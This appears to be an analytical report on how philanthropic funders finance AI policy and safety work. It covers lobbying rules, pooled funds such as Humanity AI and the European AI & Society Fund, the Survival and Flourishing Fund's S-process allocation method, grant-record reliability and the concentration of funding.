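Lobbying here means only asking legislators to support or oppose particular legislation, or urging the public to press them about it. It does not include comments on a federal agency's draft rules or testimony that a legislative committee has requested in writing. It also excludes a full and fair analysis of a bill, even one that takes a side, provided it does not directly urge readers to contact their legislators. A foundation could therefore pay a think tank to study an AI liability bill and answer a Senate committee's written questions about it, but not to visit senators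 and ask for their votes.

Foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, but they may give general operating support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as there is no agreement that the money will pay for lobbying. They may also fund a specific project that includes some lobbying, up to the cost of the rest of the project. If a charity plans a $300,000 project on automated hiring and budgets $60,000 for lobbying, a foundation can safely give up to $240,000. A second foundation can apply the same test to its own grant, so the two could together cover the full $300,000 without either earmarking money for lobbying.

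Because Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is a public charity, it can decide to use a foundation's unearmarked money to pay for some lobbying. The foundation owes no tax if it had no agreement that this would happen.

However, the sponsor has its own lobbying limit. Many public charities choose to have the IRS judge their lobbying by a formula, which lets them spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their yearly charitable spending and smaller shares of the rest, with a cap of $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap when its charitable spending reaches $17 million a year. If a sponsor with 100 projects used the formula, the projects would share at most $1 million, or an average of $10,000 each. A large sponsor can usually allow more lobbying by giving general operating support to many separate charities, each with its own limit.

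The rules also apply to lobbying in Europe, because the IRS counts foreign laws as legislation. An American foundation cannot earmark a grant for lobbying either Congress or the European Parliament. If it gives money abroad under expenditure responsibility, its contract must bar the recipient from using any of the money for lobbying.

These rules let a foundation try to change policy, but they influence which methods it prefers. Studies, training, journalism and meetings with officials about regulations are simple to fund, while a campaign for a named bill requires legal advice. A pooled fund that wants its grantees to campaign can help most by giving them unrestricted money, though this makes it harder to tell afterwards what the money paid for.

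### A committee of funders in Europe

Every funding partner of the European AI & Society Fund takes part in its Steering Committee, which helps set the fund's direction. The co-directors report to the committee, and their staff run the grantmaking. Recent co-chairs came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, and Luminate, which belongs to the same family of organisations as Omidyar Network.

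The partners contribute very different amounts. Luminate gave $1 million, while Ford's grant averages $150,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the European AI & Society Fund's reported annual income of €5.5 million. If all partners have an equal voice, a small contribution lets a foundation influence how the others' money is spent.

A committee like this shapes the agenda mostly before anyone applies. When the EU's AI Act was coming into force, the European AI & Society Fund offered up to €60,000 for work to advance social justice in how governments implemented it. Another call offered up to €200,000 for projects to hold people accountable for harm from AI. Both calls reflect a view that laws already passed were the best opportunity. A group that wanted to reopen the Act and ban more uses of AI could still have applied, but it would have had a better chance if it described its work as implementation.

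The themes also have to suit some 18 funders, whose interests range from human rights to social policy. Accountability for harm is broad enough to satisfy most of them. The fund spent €2 million on 15 accountability projects, including efforts to defend workers' rights, hold data centre operators responsible for environmental damage, and tackle AI profiling of Black and migrant communities. Because the theme is so broad, the staff and their advisers make many of the real choices when they compare applications.

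The fund has also put €1.8 million into renewing support for 14 organisations for two more years, or about €64,000 each per year. Small groups need this stability, particularly when laws take years to have an effect. But renewals use money that could have gone to newcomers, and a committee may find it easier to agree on grantees it already knows.

### Invitations and an open call at Humanity AI

In May 2026, Humanity AI made its first pooled grants, giving $8 million to 12 organisations it had invited. Invitations are quick, and they save other groups from writing proposals that have no chance. They also favour organisations the funders already know.

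The coalition then held an open competition for $10 million. It began accepting applications on 10 September 2026, held an online information session four days later and closed on 21 October. According to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), proposals had to be led by the communities that AI affects and had to fall within one of three areas:

- education, with a preference for work led by students and educators
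- labour and the economy, with a preference for work led by workers and their organisations
- humanities, arts and culture, with a preference for work led by artists, writers, scholars and others in the field

Within those areas, an applicant could try to shape the rules for AI, build AI that a community controls, or challenge AI that a community does not want. Humanity AI's examples include a teachers' assembly that writes guidelines for schools and a workers' coalition that opposes AI surveillance on the job.

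Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years. Humanity AI described three tiers, mainly to help applicants decide how much to request:

- $75,000 to $150,000 suits a focused project by one person, an exploratory partnership or a contained pilot.
- $150,000 to $500,000 suits work that needs sustained time, such as a small organisation with a full-time team on one project.
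- $500,000 to $1 million suits a large coalition, a project with heavy technical costs or an ambitious pilot.

The fund has not reserved money for any tier. It could make as few as ten grants or as many as 133, and the number will affect the field about as much as the choice of winners. Ten grants of $1 million could each pay for several staff for three years. A $75,000 grant spread over the same period provides $25,000 a year, less than one full salary. Humanity AI plans to pay grants upfront where it can, which helps groups with little cash.

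Humanity AI ruled out projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools or promote particular ones, and research that does not also advance community leadership and action. A university economist's study of how scheduling software affects nurses' pay would probably be ineligible on its own, but a nurses' association could propose the same study as part of a campaign for new workplace standards. Humanity AI would then be funding research with a planned use, which could make the findings more likely to lead to change. But if the study found that the software raised pay, the association would face an awkward choice about whether to publicize a result that might weaken its campaign.

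The economist might reasonably feel misled. At the launch, Omidyar Network's Michele Jawando had spoken of supporting scientists, academics and researchers as well as advocates and young people. Fast Company Middle East quoted Jawando's hope that they would raise issues "so that you can then empower the policymakers". Members can still fund pure research through their own aligned grants, and the call may be for a different part of the coalition's work. But an outsider who sees only the call would conclude that Humanity AI wants organisers more than scholars.

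Democracy and security, two of the coalition's five priorities, are not among the call's three areas. A voting rights group worried about fake videos of candidates therefore has no obvious category, while a theatre company worried about fake actors fits easily under culture. Some work on democracy can still qualify because the call covers attempts to change rules at any level of government, provided they concern education, work or culture. Security projects have fewer ways to qualify. Engineers who want to test whether AI systems can resist hackers would probably need a school or union as a partner, and a reason for that partner to lead.

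Humanity AI also gave priority to open-weight and open-source models over closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so a community need not depend on a company that may raise prices or withdraw the product. The preference applies only where an AI model is central to the proposal, and projects that use no AI are eligible. It gives teams that would have built their tools on a commercial chatbot a financial reason to consider an open model instead. They may keep using that model after the grant ends, because switching takes work.

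The OpenAI Foundation's fund for community nonprofits also supports arts and culture, but it aims to help nonprofits explore how AI could strengthen their work, and it lets grantees choose any tool or none. A community theatre could honestly apply to both funds. It would tell the OpenAI Foundation what AI might do for its audience, and propose protecting its actors and writers in its application to the other fund. The work it did with the money could then follow what it had proposed.

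Lever for Change, a nonprofit that runs grant competitions, collected the applications for Humanity AI. It also manages MacArthur's much larger competition, 100&Change, which has an elaborate judging process. Applicants first review one another's proposals. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Funding FAQ*, each surviving proposal is then scored by at least five outside judges from a panel that has included 699 people from many fields. MacArthur chose a broad panel partly because specialists often struggle with ideas outside their discipline. Broad panels can reduce the influence of a foundation's existing contacts, but judges can choose only among applications that meet the criteria.

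Goldberg described Humanity AI's call as "an invitation to the communities living with AI's consequences to set the agenda". This is partly fair, because a group of teachers can decide what they want from AI in schools, but the funders chose the list of topics, which included schools but not elections. They also gave applicants just under six weeks, which is manageable for a union with a grant writer but hard for a group that has never worked on AI and must first find partners and perhaps a sponsor.

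### An algorithm for disagreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more unusual method, the S-process. Jaan Tallinn, its main donor, is the only funder in its recent rounds, so the money is not strictly a pool. But the method addresses the same problem as a pool, which is how several people with different opinions can share one budget.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which 12 outside evaluators, called recommenders, assessed the applications. The S stands for simulation. Each recommender estimated the value of giving each applicant another dollar, which economists call marginal value, and how that value would fall as the grant grew. For example, the first $50,000 might let a small research group hire its only engineer, while the fifth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office.

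A simplified case with one recommender and $175,000 shows how the calculation works. The recommender thinks the marginal value of funding is 1 − x/200 for project X and 0.8 − y/250 for project Y, where x and y are the total amounts given to each project, in thousands of dollars.

The first dollar is worth 1 at X and only 0.8 at Y, so all the early money goes to X. After $40,000, X's marginal value has also fallen to 0.8. From then on the algorithm gives money to both projects, at rates that keep their marginal values equal. Y's value falls more slowly, so Y gets $5 for every $4 that goes to X. The remaining $135,000 therefore divides into $60,000 for X and $75,000 for Y. X ends with $100,000 and Y with $75,000, and a further dollar would be worth 0.5 at either:

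1 − 100/200 = 0.5 and 0.8 − 75/250 = 0.5

No other division does better by this recommender's own estimates. The total value of all the dollars is 123.75 for this split, compared with about 98 if X received everything. An even split of $87,500 each would score about 123. The algorithm is therefore most useful for avoiding large mistakes, and arguing over the last few thousand dollars would gain little.

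The estimates can also be distorted fairly simply. In the example, Y can use at most $200,000, the point at which its marginal value reaches zero. If Y persuaded the recommender that it could use up to $400,000, its estimated marginal value would fall half as fast, as 0.8 − y/500. Its grant would then rise from $75,000 to about $96,000, and X's would shrink to about $79,000, even though the estimated value of Y's first dollar had not changed. Applicants with ambitious expansion plans therefore have an advantage over those with modest ones, unless recommenders discount the plans.

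Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct a further dollar. The software combines his estimates with the recommenders' own figures and simulates many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discuss applications and revise their figures during the round, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. He may also make grants that the process did not support.

The fund designed the system to favour applicants that excite at least one recommender. Suppose five recommenders think a project is worthless and a sixth values its first dollar at 0.9. The average is 0.15, too low to compete with X or Y. In the S-process, the sixth recommender can still fund the project from the share of money that Tallinn has delegated to them. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, received a recommendation of $119,000 even though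 two recommenders publicly disowned it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

The 2025 results suggest that the choice of recommenders matters more than the official themes. Alongside its main track, the fund ran a Freedom Track, on preventing AI from concentrating authority, and a Fairness Track, on using AI to help people with little power. The fund had expected the three Freedom recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. Applications flagged only for the Freedom Track received $1.11 million from all the recommenders combined. The fund acknowledged that the Freedom recommenders had supported work far outside their theme. An applicant to this fund needs to interest only one recommender with a large enough share of the money, whereas Humanity AI treats applicants outside its three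 areas as ineligible.

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund must at least skim every application that has received a small early grant, called a speculation grant, from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. Recommenders can also choose to evaluate applications without one, but the fund reports that more than 95 percent of applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. This does not mean that most applicants get through, because the figure leaves out applications that received no early grant and that no recommender chose to evaluate. A whole round takes six to eight months, so the early grants also help groups that cannot wait.

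The budget for the S-process is flexible. The fund expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in 2025, but the total came to $34.9 million. About $9.7 million of that is in matching pledges, which Tallinn will pay only if other donors also contribute. For 2026 the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These sums are much larger than the $2 million round of late 2019 listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

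After the money has run out, the fund can still use the recommenders' figures to simulate a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates who would have received an extra $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 more in the smaller case and $1.21 million more in the larger. Another donor can use the list without repeating the evaluation, but this extends the judgement of the same 12 people to money that Tallinn does not control. The figures are still personal estimates, and how well such informal evaluations work is a separate question.

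### Ten separate chances or one

Pooling can reduce the variety of work that gets funded, even if every funder is open-minded. An unusual proposal, such as a plan by hospital porters to design their own AI scheduling system, might have a 10 percent chance of a grant from each of ten funders. If the funders decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the porters have about a 65 percent chance of at least one grant. If the funders merge into a single committee that is as hard to persuade as each of them was, that chance falls to 10 percent.

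Suppose ten independent funders each have a 10 percent chance of giving an unusual proposal $50,000. The applicant would receive $50,000 on average, the same as from a pooled fund whose committee has a 10 percent chance of giving $500,000. But the pooled fund would support fewer proposals. Out of 100, the separate funders would support about 65, more than half of them with a single $50,000 grant, while the committee would support about ten with $500,000 each. Many small grants are better for finding out which ideas have promise, but a project that needs $400,000 to start gains little from $50,000.

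The gap is smaller in practice because funders do not judge independently. They attend the same meetings, read the same reports, and ask one another about applicants. If the ten funders followed a single shared opinion half the time and judged separately the rest, the porters' chance of at least one grant would be about 38 percent. If the funders always agreed, the chance would be 10 percent, and merging would not reduce it.

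Most pooling is also partial. Humanity AI's members still make their own grants, so a group the pool rejects can still apply to Ford or Mellon. If the pool were an eleventh independent funder, the porters' chances would rise to 69 percent. But members may take the pool's refusal as a bad sign, or start sending everyone who asks about AI to the pool.

The example also leaves out the work of applying. Ten proposals at 30 hours each would take the porters 300 hours, which they do not have. If they could manage only two, their chance would fall from 65 percent to 19 percent. Many foundations do not accept uninvited proposals, so a newcomer may have only one open call to apply to.

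A pool can recover much of the lost variety by letting any one member approve a grant alone. With ten members, the porters would again have a 65 percent chance of getting a grant, and they would need to write only one application. The S-process works roughly this way. The drawback is that the other nine members must sometimes let their money go to projects they think are a waste, which is harder for foundations with separate boards than for advisers spending one donor's money.

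## What grant records show

Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026. The Ford Foundation, one of its members, lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. The Mellon Foundation, another member, lists nine, leaving out the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Both also list $3 million for AI Civics, a programme meant to give communities a say over AI, but neither shows how that sum is split between the two organisations behind it.

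The missing figures come from announcements about the recipients. Data & Society (2026), the research institute that leads AI Civics, said it would receive $2 million. Its partner, the Digital Public Library of America, received $1.1 million, according to Japan's National Diet Library (*米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領*, 2026). The 12 grants therefore total $8.1 million, so as of May the pool had named recipients for only 1.6 percent of the $500 million pledge. Including the $10 million open call raises the share to 3.6 percent.

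### Where grant records come from

A press release is usually the first public record of a grant, and the funder decides what goes in it. Foundation databases tend to be more exact. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard filed the first, $300,000 in 2025, under "Special Initiatives" and the second, $150,000 in 2026, under a heading that includes democracy and rights. A search for democracy grants would therefore find only the second. The entry also doesn't show whether Packard, a member of Humanity AI, counts either grant towards the coalition's $500 million.

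Tax filings come out later but are more complete. A US private foundation's annual return, which anyone can read, must list every grant it paid, and public charities list most of their larger grants to American organisations. Humanity AI's grants should appear on the return of its sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, mixed in with those of more than 100 other projects. If the sponsor's accounting year ends in December, the return covering the May 2026 grants is due in May 2027, or in November 2027 with the usual extension.

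Manifund, a platform where people publicly post projects to raise money, runs a database called Trace that combines funders' lists, tax filings, recipients' announcements and estimates. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, which Manifund warns may be wrong. Some amounts are also guesses. Trace has individual grants for only 9 percent of the $47 million in lifetime giving it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a fast-moving pool with many donors.

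Researchers usually list each grant with its funder, recipient, date, amount and purpose, then label it by topic. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* did this for the Survival and Flourishing Fund using the websites of 89 recommended organisations, and put 86 percent of the money under AI. This is a sensible shortcut, but a website describes the whole organisation, and the grant may pay for only a small part of its work.

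### Late, doubled and hidden money

Coefficient Giving's public grant lists run months behind its decisions. It reported committing $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in August 2026 alone. But in mid-October, the two lists that cover most of its AI work showed only about $287 million for the year so far, by Manifund's count. They did not include the $160 million grant to Resolution, which Coefficient had announced in July. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 figure on one list fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

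A correction can even remove a recipient who received money. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher after objecting to his public statements. His name disappeared from that year's recommendations, although he had already received an early grant. Announced funding may also never be given. The Navigation Fund once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found that this did not seem to have happened and that the figure was no longer on the fund's website.

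Regranting can cause grant records to count the same money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has since made 1,276 grants of its own, worth $9.15 million. A database that included both sets of grants could double-count up to $9.15 million.

Regranting can also make a grantee's funding look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research group, in 2025. They include Coefficient and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Coefficient, under its old name, helped found the center with $55 million over five years.

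Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities, hide the donor's identity. The donor can claim a tax deduction when contributing to the account and recommends grants from it later. The charity's tax return lists the recipients without linking them to account holders. If an engineer at an AI company gives $2 million to a think tank this way, the public record shows a gift from the charity that runs the account.

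The stated purpose of a grant may reveal little about how the money will be used. Humanity AI's grant to the Council on Foreign Relations is for "policy-relevant ideas and analysis" and public discussion of important AI issues, which could cover most of what a foreign policy institute might do on AI. Stated purposes can also differ between copies of the same announcement. In Ford's copy, the Center for Democracy and Technology is to work through "advocacy, legislative, and regulatory engagement", while Mellon's copy omits "legislative". Someone estimating how much of the money might support lobbying could classify that grant differently depending on which copy they read.

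### Who received Humanity AI's first $8 million

Going by their stated purposes, the 12 grants sort roughly as follows.

| Recipient | Amount | Main type of work | Closest Humanity AI heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | $2,000,000 | Public education | Democracy |
| Digital Public Library of America | $1,100,000 | Public education | Democracy |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research | Labour and economy |
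| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy research | Security |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Advocacy | Democracy |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Advocacy | Labour and economy |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Advocacy | No clear heading |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Community research | No clear heading |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Bringing groups together | No clear heading |
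| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Journalism | Democracy |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges | Education |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology | Humanities and culture |

Public education receives 38 percent of the money, all of it through AI Civics. Five policy and advocacy groups share another 31 percent, and journalism gets 6 percent. None of the 12 recipients is a university.

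Which issue the coalition appears to favour depends on how one classifies AI Civics, which Data & Society describes as a public education programme to build democratic power over technology. If AI Civics counts as democracy work, democracy is the main issue, with $4.1 million, or 51 percent of the total, and education has 6 percent. If it counts as education instead, democracy's share falls to 12 percent and education's rises to 44 percent.

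If the AI Civics grant is counted under democracy rather than education, the other education grant, the labour grants and the culture grant total only $2 million. The $10 million open call covers these three areas, so it may be partly an attempt to make up for the low funding. Security received at most $500,000, and the call does not cover it.

Humanity AI presents itself as a counterweight to the technology companies, but it gave a grant to the Partnership on AI, which five of those companies founded. The grant is for bringing industry together with academics, civil society and the media. A list of recipients is a poor guide to how hostile a funder is to the industry.

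The ten equal grants suggest that the fund chose a standard amount rather than fitting each grant to the recipient's budget. A $500,000 grant could transform a small arts group but would matter much less to the Council on Foreign Relations.

At least four of the 12 have also received money separately from a member foundation. Three received part of the MacArthur Foundation's first $10 million in aligned grants: AI Now ($2 million), the Pulitzer Center ($1 million) and Data & Society ($500,000). The fourth, the Digital Public Library of America, had already received $250,000 from MacArthur in 2020. Another MacArthur grant supported the library while it was starting a project on algorithmic bias in the systems libraries use to find information.

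These four organisations received half of the pool's $8.1 million, so at least half of the money went to groups that members had funded before. The share could be higher, because the grant databases of the other nine members were not checked. The announcement from Mellon, one of those nine, used a photograph of Kinfolk Tech taken for the foundation, which suggests an existing relationship but does not prove an earlier grant.

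MacArthur's grants also show that aligned grants can differ from the pool's. They include $2 million each for the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics, $1 million each for New America and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and $500,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Research institutions are much more prominent among these grants than among the pool's. One of MacArthur's largest grants went to a British university, although Humanity AI says it supports US-based efforts.

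MacArthur and the pool have together given AI Now $2.5 million. The two grants appear to have separate purposes, since MacArthur's is for work on national security and the pool's is for work on labour, climate and government. But either grant may free up AI Now's other money for different work.

Funders seem mostly to have chosen groups already doing related work, rather than redirected groups to new work. Even AI Civics, the largest new project, grew out of earlier public events, including a series that Data & Society ran with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. The most likely case of redirection is Student Defense, a legal group known mainly for suing on behalf of students. It will now help colleges decide how to adopt AI, though it may already have been planning to do so.

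### The 2017 fund and the European renewals

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund concentrated its money much more heavily. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, $5.9 million of its $7.6 million first round went to the two centres represented on its board, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million, an average of about $243,000 each. They included groups in Hong Kong, Rio de Janeiro, Cambridge and Brussels, so the fund was more international than Humanity AI's pool, although most of its money went to Massachusetts.

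AI Now and Data & Society were among those seven. In 2017 AI Now planned to study bias, data collection and health care, and Data & Society planned to study the hidden human labour in automated systems. Both have now received money from two coalitions, nine years apart, and Omidyar Network belonged to each coalition. This could reflect consistently good work or a small circle of contacts, but the grant lists don't show which.

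It is also hard to tell how much of the 2017 money funded new initiatives. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* describes the grants as being for "new and ongoing initiatives" but does not divide the money between the two.

The European AI & Society Fund spreads its money more evenly, but gives much of it to organisations it already supports. In its latest round of renewals, worth €1.8 million, it assessed proposals from 24 existing grantees, renewed 14 and ended support for the other ten (European AI & Society Fund, *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*). The largest grant, €200,000, went to a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that works on enforcing the EU's AI Act. At least 11 of the 14 had also received money in an earlier round of renewals (European AI & Society Fund, *Announcing €2m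 further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*, 2024).

| Round | Total | Recipients | Share of the two largest grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 fund, first round | $7.6 million | 9 | 78% |
| Humanity AI, May 2026 | $8.1 million | 12 | 38% |
| European fund, latest renewals | €1.8 million | 14 | 21% |

The size of a grant can change when it is renewed. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that reviews algorithms used by governments and companies, went from €60,430 to €179,400. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, fell from €160,000 to €120,000. The new grants cover two years, longer than the earlier ones, so Algorithm Audit's yearly funding less than tripled and European Digital Rights' fell by more than a quarter.

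### How concentrated is catastrophic-risk funding?

Among catastrophic-risk funders, giving is concentrated in one organization, Coefficient Giving. Manifund's estimates for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for $409 million, or 72 percent. Longview is second with $60 million. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building lowers the total to about $508 million and Coefficient's share to 69 percent. The total includes some double counting and lacks a 2025 figure for one large pool, the Astralis Foundation, but such errors would have to be very large to change this concentration.

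Manifund's estimates for 2026 come to about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much. Coefficient's share falls to about 54 percent, partly because the OpenAI Foundation joins the field with an expected $250 million. The estimates also include $200 million from Longview and about $100 million each from Macroscopic and Astralis. Many of these figures are targets rather than grants, so the 2026 total is best read as what funders hoped to give. Longview has since removed the page with its target.

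The money is more concentrated by donor than by funder. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so most still came from Tuna and Moskovitz, who fund Good Ventures.

In 2026 Moskovitz also began funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose only previous donor was Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz is funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in its main round. He is also a donor to Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, and was expected to give it about $5 million for its first round. A safety group with grants from three different funders could therefore be receiving Moskovitz's money from all three.

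There are few signs of new donors on this scale. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newcomers.

The split between technical and policy work is much less certain, and the latest usable figures are for 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* compiled individually documented grants and found $24.6 million for technical safety that year and $18.4 million for governance, which had received $0.4 million in 2018. Governance received about 43 percent of the combined 2023 total. The comparison leaves out fieldbuilding, such as fellowships and training, which received more than either category over the whole period, and some of those fellows will have gone into policy.

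The $58 million difference between Coefficient Giving's $351 million figure and the $409 million in its public lists is not a reliable measure of its policy funding. The $351 million includes grants missing from the lists, and the lists may include work on risks other than AI. Better figures may come now that Coefficient has a separate team for US AI policy.

Individual calls for proposals are easier to classify. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. It was the same size as Humanity AI's open call and closed two days later. The two families of funders therefore had roughly equal budgets for these autumn calls, although their overall spending differs hugely.

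*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also draws the doubtful conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It records about $335 million in individual grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone says it committed in 2025. Government programmes often announce their budgets, so a list of documented grants may cover public money more fully than private giving.

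### Money linked to AI companies

In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, six times the total of Humanity AI's first 12 grants. The grants average about $307,000 and reach 35 states and Washington, D.C. The foundation had launched another $50 million fund of the same kind the year before. Most of the 2026 recipients are new to the fund, which makes it look more open than the coalitions, but a fund in its second year has few past grantees to renew.

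The two funders sometimes support the same kind of institution for different reasons. Humanity AI is paying for library programmes that help people judge AI and influence how their communities adopt it. The OpenAI Foundation funds the Library Foundation of Los Angeles, which supports a library system that gives the public free access to new AI technologies. Both could teach people about AI, but only Humanity AI's programmes are mainly meant to give the public control over it.

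Other gifts are as large or larger. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI. According to Manifund, the chip company Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is half of Humanity AI's five-year pledge, although computing power is harder to value than cash.

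The safety money is harder to trace than the community grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not check how much of the money was going to people who might criticise OpenAI.

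Some safety funders limit their financial ties to the AI industry. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies, but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its policy grants cannot raise the value of its own investments.

The companies and their investors can also spend money on elections, which private foundations may not do. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, about as much as Humanity AI's average yearly budget. Meta alone reported about $24 million in federal lobbying in 2024, more than Humanity AI's pool had announced by May 2026. But Meta's total includes lobbying on subjects such as privacy and competition, and American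 companies do not have to report their spending by subject.

These sums do not directly measure influence. A million dollars might buy a few weeks of advertising in a close congressional primary or pay several researchers for three years.

### Following the applicants who lose

Grant records show which organisations keep receiving money, but a foundation's rate of repeat funding in AI needs to be compared with its rate in other fields. Suppose 60 percent of a foundation's housing grants go to past grantees. If 60 percent of its AI grants do too, the foundation may simply like to renew grants. If the AI figure is 90 percent, the foundation more likely has a closed group of grantees in this field. The same database can supply both figures.

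A list of grant recipients can't show what Data & Society would have done without the $2 million it received. To estimate that, researchers would need to know which applicants were narrowly rejected and track what happened to their projects.

The European AI & Society Fund's ten former grantees offer a rough version of this test. The fund's money probably kept them working on AI if most have returned to their earlier causes by 2028, and probably didn't if most are still in the field. The comparison would be imperfect because the fund presumably renewed the groups it considered strongest.

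A smaller competition would allow a closer comparison of projects that won grants and projects that didn't. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all the winners came from that group, 58 endorsed projects received no grant. In a year, someone could check how many of the 58 exist and how they compare with the 33 winners. Humanity AI could make the same study possible by keeping a list of the finalists in its open call and asking their permission to share it.

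## What grantees, funders and evaluators report

In February 2023, the European AI & Society Fund asked its grantees how they paid for their work on AI and promised not to show the answers to its partner foundations. Grantees feared that discussing their fundraising openly would hurt their chances of getting grants, according to a footnote in the fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023).

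Grantees had good reason to be careful about admitting money problems, because two-thirds of them also received money directly from at least one of the fund's partners. A group that said it was nearly broke might have deterred a foundation it was counting on for a separate grant.

### The European grantees in private and in public

At the time, the fund was supporting 30 organisations with money from 14 foundations. The survey was voluntary and grantees could answer in any format, which saved them work but made the answers hard to compare. The review does not report how many of the 30 replied.

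The grantees who replied named 41 philanthropic funders in total, but they relied heavily on three of the fund's partners, Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding. Several were worried because some of these foundations were rethinking their strategies. Many said they would have to cut their AI work sharply, or stop it, if nobody renewed their funding. They most wanted core support lasting several years. Some groups without it could offer staff only short-term contracts.

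Grantees also said other funding was hard to find. Some avoided European Commission grants because of the paperwork. Many could not get an introduction to foundations that accept applications only by invitation, so the European AI & Society Fund had begun suggesting suitable grantees to its partners. This helps the groups it suggests, but also gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the fund's staff.

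In April 2023, 16 grantees of the European AI & Society Fund sent it written reports on their work. All had won grants through its first open call and started work in 2021. The fund's *Impact report* (2023) names each organisation and summarises what they wrote. It says that all 16 significantly increased their capacity thanks to the funding. Some hired specialists, such as an AI analyst at the Polish group Moje Państwo and a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Others paid for research or outside help with communications.

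The two accounts are compatible, since a group can hire an analyst in 2021 and be unable to pay them in 2024. But when every grantee reports a significant gain, readers cannot tell from the reports which grants worked better. The new jobs are the most convincing part of the reports because outsiders can check whether they exist.

The reports also contain some of the best evidence that a fund can redirect organisations to new work. AI was a new field for three of the 16: the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, Friends of the Earth Europe and Health Action International. Health Action International said it learned how important the EU's AI Act was from meetings with other grantees, and then built an advocacy programme around it. It had also found that few health charities were working on the Act. In this case the fund's meetings seem to have mattered as well as its money.

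Even so, all three had applied for a grant to work on AI, so they must already have had some interest in it. Four others, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, were established technology groups that used the money to do more advocacy. In their case, the funder seems to have chosen groups that already did this kind of work rather than changed what they worked on.

It is less clear whether the redirected groups would stay in the field. The fund found that grantees established in areas such as health, migration and the environment had more secure finances than the technology groups, but might not keep working on AI after their grants ended. This is plausible, because they have other work to return to, but grantees hoping for renewal would also have a reason to say it. The fund did not share the survey answers with its partners, but the staff who run its grantmaking read them.

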